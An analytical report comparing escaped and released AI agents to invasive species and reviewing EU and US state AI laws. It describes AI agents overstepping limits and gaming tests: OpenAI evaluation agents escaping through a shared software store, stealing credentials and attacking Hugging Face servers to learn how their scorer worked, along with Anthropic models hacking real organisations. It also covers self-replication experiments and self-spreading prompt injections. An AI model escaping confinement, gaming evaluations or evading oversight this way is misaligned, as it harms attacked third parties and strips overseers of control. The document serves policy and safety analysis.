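Agent software has also become public without the model's weights. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the software that turns its model into a coding agent, as *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) describes. Anyone who copied the software still needed a model to run it with.

The running agent is the most useful thing to compare, because only something that acts can be uncontrolled in the sense defined above. The table gives each category's closest equivalent for a running agent.

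| Category | Closest equivalent for AI | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Someone publishes weights, or sets an agent loose on purpose | Publishing is routine; attackers use AI tools, but direct them |
| Escape | An agent gets out of a test or internal deployment | Documented |
| Contaminant | An agent arrives inside software or a model that someone installs | Documented for harmful code; hypothetical for a whole agent |
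| Stowaway | General infrastructure carries an agent along | Documented for messages; hypothetical for a whole agent |
| Corridor | An agent spreads through a new link between separate systems | Documented inside one company |
| Unaided | An agent copies itself onward from a system where it is already uncontrolled | Tested only in evaluations |

### Release

Publishing a model's weights is closer to selling seeds to gardeners than to a release, even though the developer intends other people to have them. Under the CBD scheme, a release puts an organism into the wild, and most people who download a model run it on a computer they control. If an agent later got out of a user's control, it would count as an escape under the scheme's rule about the purpose of the import.

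Setting an agent loose on purpose is a better match for release. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, relying on a USA Today report, says the FBI warned on 13 November 2026 about hackers using an open-source AI tool to automate break-ins. But the hackers direct these agents, so this is misuse, not loss of control. An agent that someone launches and then deliberately abandons would be a clear release, but that case is still hypothetical.

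### Escape

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in test environments that it had tried to isolate from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. From 8 July, agents used a flaw in a shared software store to get onto the internet, where they found Hugging Face users' login details. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

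The evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as set, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable", so the details are less certain than the overall picture.

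OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases of its Claude models gaining unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models were instructed to break into a fictional target and told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic stated that Claude had not copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape.

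Anthropic revised part of this account in September. In July it had said that the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. After further analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing this, despite considerable evidence against it. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, and reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found no other case as serious.

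All of these cases are escapes under the CBD scheme, because the developers had meant to confine the agents. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, while Anthropic's went through an opening that was already there. The scheme doesn't distinguish between the two, just as it classifies a mink the same way whether it digs under the fence or walks out through an open gate. What the agents "believed" doesn't affect the category either, although it matters a great deal for preventing similar cases.

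There have been other escapes. Kommersant's *Как ИИ выходил из-под контроля за последний год* reports that agents left the test environment in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of their 19 unauthorised actions. Big Technology's *Here’s Everything OpenAI’s Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking* reports that a Meta model broke into another company during a test after researchers accidentally gave it internet access, and that Australia's prime minister accused OpenAI's agents of hacking into the national health insurance system in June.

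*From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) noted in mid-September that most of the known episodes began in deliberately difficult security tests. This may reflect where companies looked as much as where escapes happen, since Anthropic's first review covered only security tests. Its second search was much wider and is better evidence, at least for Anthropic.

Some disclosures involve no pathway. On 18 November OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so nothing left the system.

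### Contaminant, stowaway and corridor

The best example of a contaminant comes from Anthropic's tests. Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to a public library that programmers install code from. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. This resembles a contaminant because the harmful code arrived in a package that users installed on purpose. But the package contained ordinary harmful code, not a model, so the agent itself did not spread to the 15 systems.

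OpenAI has also found text that spreads from one agent to another, though only in simulations (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). An agent that reads the text copies it into its own emails and files, where the next agent finds it. Such text is hard to classify for the same reason as wood packaging. It is a contaminant if the email counts as goods that somebody meant to send, and a stowaway if the email only carries other things.

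The nearest documented case to a stowaway is a set of messages on public websites. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's agents left data for one another on ten sites besides a German wiki already known about. One of the ten belonged to a high-school chemistry teacher. The agents used comment and editing functions that were open to anyone, which is more like spam than a break-in. Again, only information moved, and a website doesn't travel as a ship does. A closer match would be a routine backup that copied an agent's files to another data centre without anyone noticing, but this is hypothetical.

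OpenAI's shared software store fits the corridor category better. The company had connected its separate test environments to one store so that agents could install the programs they needed. Agents then used the store to exchange messages and files between environments and eventually to reach the internet. Similarly, people built the Suez Canal for ships, but marine species also spread through it. However, an agent that leaves confinement through the store is still an escape under the CBD scheme, as is a mink that leaves a farm through a drain. The corridor category describes the traffic between the test environments, through which agents passed on their discoveries while staying in place.

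### Can agents spread by themselves?

To spread unaided, an already uncontrolled agent would have to make working copies of itself elsewhere. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides this into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying out the model's weights, starting a copy on another computer, and keeping it running for a long time. The five models tested succeeded at many of the component tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

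Later models did much better on part of this. In tests by the research group Palisade Research, agents broke into another computer and started a working copy of a model there, which then attacked the next computer. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. In one run, an agent based on the open-weight model Qwen left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India.

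The 81% should not be read as the chance of an outbreak. The target computers had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. Models such as Claude and GPT cannot reach their own weights, so in their tests they installed Qwen instead. That is a serious security problem, but the installed model is not a copy of the one that carried out the attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that even moderate monitoring could make the results look far less alarming.

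Palisade also built a simulator in which Anthropic's Opus model produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable computers, and the researchers describe the result as an upper limit. In the real world, an agent would have to find vulnerable computers powerful enough to run a model.

Clark describes a separate laboratory prototype, a computer virus built by researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. It runs an open-weight model on the computing power of the machines it infects, and uses the model to find ways to infect more. This is the closest tested equivalent of unaided spread, since the virus needs neither its maker's computers nor a commercial model.

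### Has any agent stayed out of control?

By late November 2026, nobody had disclosed a case of an agent keeping itself running outside its operator's control. In invasion biology terms, the disclosed cases included escapes but no established population. The attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not determine. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with models in the main family by 23 July and locked their weights, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

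It is debatable whether the July agents were ever fully uncontrolled. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the episode a "significant loss of control", and nobody at OpenAI was directing the attack or knew about it at the time. But OpenAI could stop the agents once it recognised the problem. Staff had noticed earlier agents misusing the software store on 27 June, and advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's slowness to recognise the problem seems to have mattered more in July than any inability to shut the agents down.

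Incidents can go unnoticed for a long time, which also weakens the evidence that no uncontrolled agent is still running. Neither of the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of them "critical" but did not discover them until months after they happened. An agent that did not depend on a developer's computers could be even harder to find.

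Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Nothing had confirmed this forecast by late November. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports speculation that AI had caused that month's outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority, but investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults.

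### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that agents can look for a way out, whereas a garden shrub drops its seeds whether or not there is a gap in the fence. OpenAI's agents searched for weaknesses because they could not complete their tasks without exploiting them, and a barrier that stopped one approach did not necessarily stop the next.

The usual calculation for repeated arrivals treats each attempt as independent, but these agents shared information. At OpenAI, one agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login details and posted them for the others, which raised the chance of success for every agent that read the message. A low escape rate among isolated agents would therefore be a poor guide to the risk from a thousand agents that can communicate.

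Copying causes a different problem. When a parrot escapes, its owner finds an empty cage, but a copied model is still where it was, so its owner may not notice the copying. A copy also doesn't need a ship, a container or a plant to carry it. Much of the CBD scheme concerns what an organism travelled with, and a regulator will often learn very little by asking that about data that can reach another continent over an ordinary network connection.

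The theft of a model's weights has no clear category. Suppose an employee steals a private model and runs it on a hidden server. The thief now controls the model instead of the developer, but it is neither a release nor an escape while the thief keeps it confined. If the thief later published the weights, the nearest precedent would be the mink that activists set free, which count as escapes. Calling this an escape would leave out the theft, which is probably what the developer and the police would most want to know about.

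"Natural range" has no equivalent either, because a model has no region where it evolved. The best substitute is the set of computers on which its developer has authorised it to run. This works for a private model in a test environment, although a new contract can quickly extend the "range". But if an open-weight model's licence allows anyone to run it anywhere, no computer is outside the range. An agent based on such a model can still be uncontrolled, but an investigator couldn't tell that from where it is running. They would have to find out whether anyone is responsible for the agent and can switch it off.

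## Do released and escaped AI agents call for different controls?

Released and escaped agents need different controls, but the same assessment of what a model can do would serve for both. A developer chooses to publish a model's weights, so someone can review that decision beforehand. An escape involves no such decision, so developers have to contain agents, monitor them and be ready to shut them down. The laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois only partly follow this division, and they barely cover users who leave agents running unattended.

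### The case for separate controls

Permits can work for releases because a developer decides when to publish a model's weights and can apply beforehand. An authority could ask for test results and refuse permission if they were bad. Nobody applies for permission before an escape or sets a date for it, so escapes need containment beforehand, monitoring and reporting while they happen, and liability afterwards.

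Release and escape also differ in whether anyone can undo them. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't delete their copies, but it can stop an escaped agent that still runs on its servers by switching off the model. OpenAI was able to shut down all work with the models behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, although the attack had wound down by then.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous ability that testing missed, and that misuse would then do €10 million of harm a month. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, and the developer blocks the misuse after three months, the expected harm is €1.5 million (0.05 × 3 × €10 million). If the weights are public and stay useful to attackers for three years, the expected harm is €18 million (0.05 × 36 × €10 million). Keeping the model on the developer's servers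 helps much less if the developer fails to notice the misuse.

Data on biological invasions add little to this argument. Released plants in the Czech Republic became invasive more than twice as often as escaped ones, but nobody has comparable rates for AI agents.

### The case for common controls

An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether its developer released it or lost control of it. The damage depends on what the agent can do, which tools it has and which computers it can reach. Hulme and his co-authors made a similar point about organisms in 2008, arguing that standardised rules would help with both releases and escapes. Testing how well an AI model can hack or copy itself helps a developer decide both whether to publish the weights and how secure a test environment has to be.

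Separate rules also give companies a reason to choose the label that suits them. Under the three state laws, for example, sharing a model mainly so that others can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A company could try to describe a wide release as a test with thousands of evaluators.

The strongest reason to consider releases and escapes together is that releases affect escapes. In Palisade Research's tests, agents based on private models installed the open-weight model Qwen on the computers they broke into. An escaped agent may therefore not need its developer's servers if someone else has published a good enough model.

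These arguments support assessing released and escaped agents in the same way more than they support controlling them in the same way. Even if one test informs both decisions, a permit to publish, which controls release, is still a different measure from a secure test environment, which is meant to prevent escape.

### The laws at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Models trained with more than 10^25 operations may fall into this class, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

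The three state laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026); and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. They share most of their definitions, apply to "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

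| Law | Separate treatment of open release? | Separate treatment of loss of control? | Who must act | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Partly: weight security ends on publication | Yes, as a named systemic risk | Model providers | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | No | Yes, in incident reports and internal-use assessments | Frontier developers | Signed September 2025 |
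| New York RAISE Act | No | Same as California | Frontier developers | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Same as California, plus audits | Frontier developers | Registration from January 2027; audits from 2028 |

None of these laws requires a developer to wait for official approval of a particular model. New York and Illinois come closest, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and does not describe the model's dangers.

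The EU code partly matches the approach that the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) recommends for intentional introductions. Before putting a model on the market, a developer must explain in detail to the Commission's AI Office why the risks are acceptable. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer, as it is on someone who wants to import a new plant. But the developer also sets the criteria and decides whether the model meets them.

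The state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models exceeded the threshold when the firm wrote, but it cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### A developer publishes its weights

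Prior review is best suited to cases where a developer publishes a model's weights, but the state laws do not treat these cases separately. The California Legislature defined "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers both selling access over the internet and publishing the weights. Either way, the developer has to publish a report on the model, and a large developer has to include a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. The developer can post the report and the weights at the same time, so nobody outside the company has time to object before the weights are public.

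According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, open-source models may be exempt from the basic duties, but those with systemic risk must still meet the additional ones. The code also requires safeguards to suit the way the developer plans to distribute the model.

Some of the safeguards the code gives as examples stop working once a model's weights are public. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data still helps, but the developer can't monitor what users ask when the model runs on their computers, and training a model to refuse dangerous requests works only until someone retrains it. Another example is to give vetted users access first and hold back the weights until the developer has seen what happens. If the risks later prove unacceptable, the developer is supposed to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. With published weights, the developer can change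 the licence and take down its own download page, but existing copies will still work.

Under the code, developers must protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them. They are also exempt if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. When one company publishes a model's weights, the requirement therefore no longer applies to any weaker model, including those that other companies want to keep private.

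That exemption reflects one of the main arguments for open weights, that withholding a model achieves little if people can already download a better one. The state laws accept a much narrower version of that argument. They disregard the risk from information that is already public, unless the only other source is another AI model. A developer whose model explains how to make a weapon can't defend itself by pointing out that a rival's model does too.

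Supporters of open weights also argue that outsiders can study a published model without asking permission, and that a few companies shouldn't control the technology. The first point has some force, because the European Commission's code lists public download as one way to give independent evaluators access, whereas the outside investigation of the July attack depended on OpenAI giving three people access. Supporters can add that the escapes disclosed in 2026 began in the systems of developers and testing bodies, not on the computers of people who had downloaded a model. But uncontrolled agents based on open-weight models would be less likely to come to light, because nobody has records of every downloaded copy, while a developer can search its own records.

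Opponents object that nobody can switch off a released model and that users can remove its safeguards. A user who removes them will probably have no duties under the state laws, which cover people who train a frontier model with more than 10^26 operations, because retraining a model to stop refusing requests usually takes far fewer. The laboratory virus that runs an open-weight model on infected machines is another reason for concern, although it has not spread outside the laboratory.

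The opponents have the better case for a model that is clearly more capable than anything already public, because a mistake there adds the most danger and is permanent. For a model that adds little, the benefits to researchers probably matter more. A government could therefore require approval only for the first kind. The claim that publication is irreversible rests on how digital files work, not on biology. But the case that permits would reduce the harm rests mostly on the comparison with released organisms, since none of these four laws has required them.

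### An agent leaves a faulty test environment

Better containment might have prevented the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. A permit to publish would have been irrelevant, because neither company was publishing anything.

All three state laws require large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased" weights from unauthorised transfer. That rule does not cover OpenAI's July incident, because the company reported no copied weights. A better fit is the clause requiring large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of these risks. The EU code also covers development before a model reaches the market, and loss of human control is one of its four specified risks, according to Gilbert + Tobin.

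Under these laws, developers largely write their own containment standards. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the framework it published, which is less than 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue. New York and Illinois can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also comes closer to requiring inspections. From 2028, an independent auditor must check every year whether a large developer has complied with the framework rules and assess its internal controls. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits.

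The reporting rules might not have covered the July attack. Under the state definitions, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Finally, it must report a model that deceives it to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the agents' behaviour met that description. The definition excludes tests designed to elicit such deception, but that exclusion may not apply because OpenAI was testing hacking.

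The deadlines differ more than the definitions. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait until it is certain. All three states require a warning within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of these deadlines helps much if the developer doesn't know what has happened, and OpenAI didn't find two incidents that it rated critical until months later.

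The developers' responses in 2026 dealt with this problem more directly. OpenAI locked the weights of the models involved and let outside investigators study the agents' behaviour. Anthropic searched its records of past runs for similar cases. Both companies could do this because the models ran on systems they controlled or kept records of. Nobody could search every downloaded copy of an open-weight model this way. These responses are direct evidence from AI for treating escapes separately from releases, though the evidence comes from only a few companies, mostly from their own accounts.

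The laws add little to liability for harm. They impose fines for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow frameworks, but none of the money goes to an organisation that an agent has attacked. The New York and Illinois acts expressly create no right for private parties to sue. Victims can still rely on other laws, but New York's act expressly leaves a developer free to argue that someone else was responsible.

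### A user leaves an agent running

Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to find new suppliers and then forgets about it. Over the next few months, the agent opens accounts, sends thousands of messages and eventually guesses a password to get into a supplier's system. The owner didn't mean to release it, but didn't supervise it. This is an escape under the CBD's rule about purpose, like a neglected pond plant that washes into a river. In biological invasions, authorities have struggled most with negligent keepers, who are numerous and hard to trace.

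The AI laws barely apply to the shop owner. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the RAISE Act does not regulate ordinary users or businesses that deploy AI as a separate class, and the other two state laws also place their duties on developers. The EU code applies to model providers, not to systems that others build with their models. The agent may not have "evaded" anyone's control, since the owner stopped paying attention. The state definitions cover cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, but only where the damage could reach the catastrophic level.

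The developer may know very little about such a case, especially if someone has altered the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes an agreement between New York's governor and legislators that a developer could describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting an incident with a model that an outsider has modified. The amending bill contains no such clause.

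Whoever is best placed to stop the agent may not be the one at fault. If the agent uses a commercial model over the internet, the company that runs the model can cut it off without first deciding whether the shop owner was careless or malicious. If it uses an open-weight model on a rented server, the company that owns the server can do the same. If everything runs on a computer in the shop, only the shop owner can stop it.

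Using the same controls for released and escaped agents makes the most sense because these controls don't depend on anyone's intention. A provider could make every agent stop after a week unless its user renews it, and could require a contact who answers complaints. The EU code mentions identifiers and incident-monitoring tools as possible safeguards for agents. Unlike the offspring of a microchipped mink, a copied agent could carry the original's identifier, although the agent or its user might remove it.

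These proposals rest mainly on the comparison with pet owners and gardeners. The main incidents disclosed in 2026 came from companies' tests and internal systems, so they don't show how often ordinary users lose track of agents or how much harm results. Weekly renewal would inconvenience people who have good reasons to run an agent for months. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the time limit, so a regulator would have to rely on server companies to find and stop those agents.
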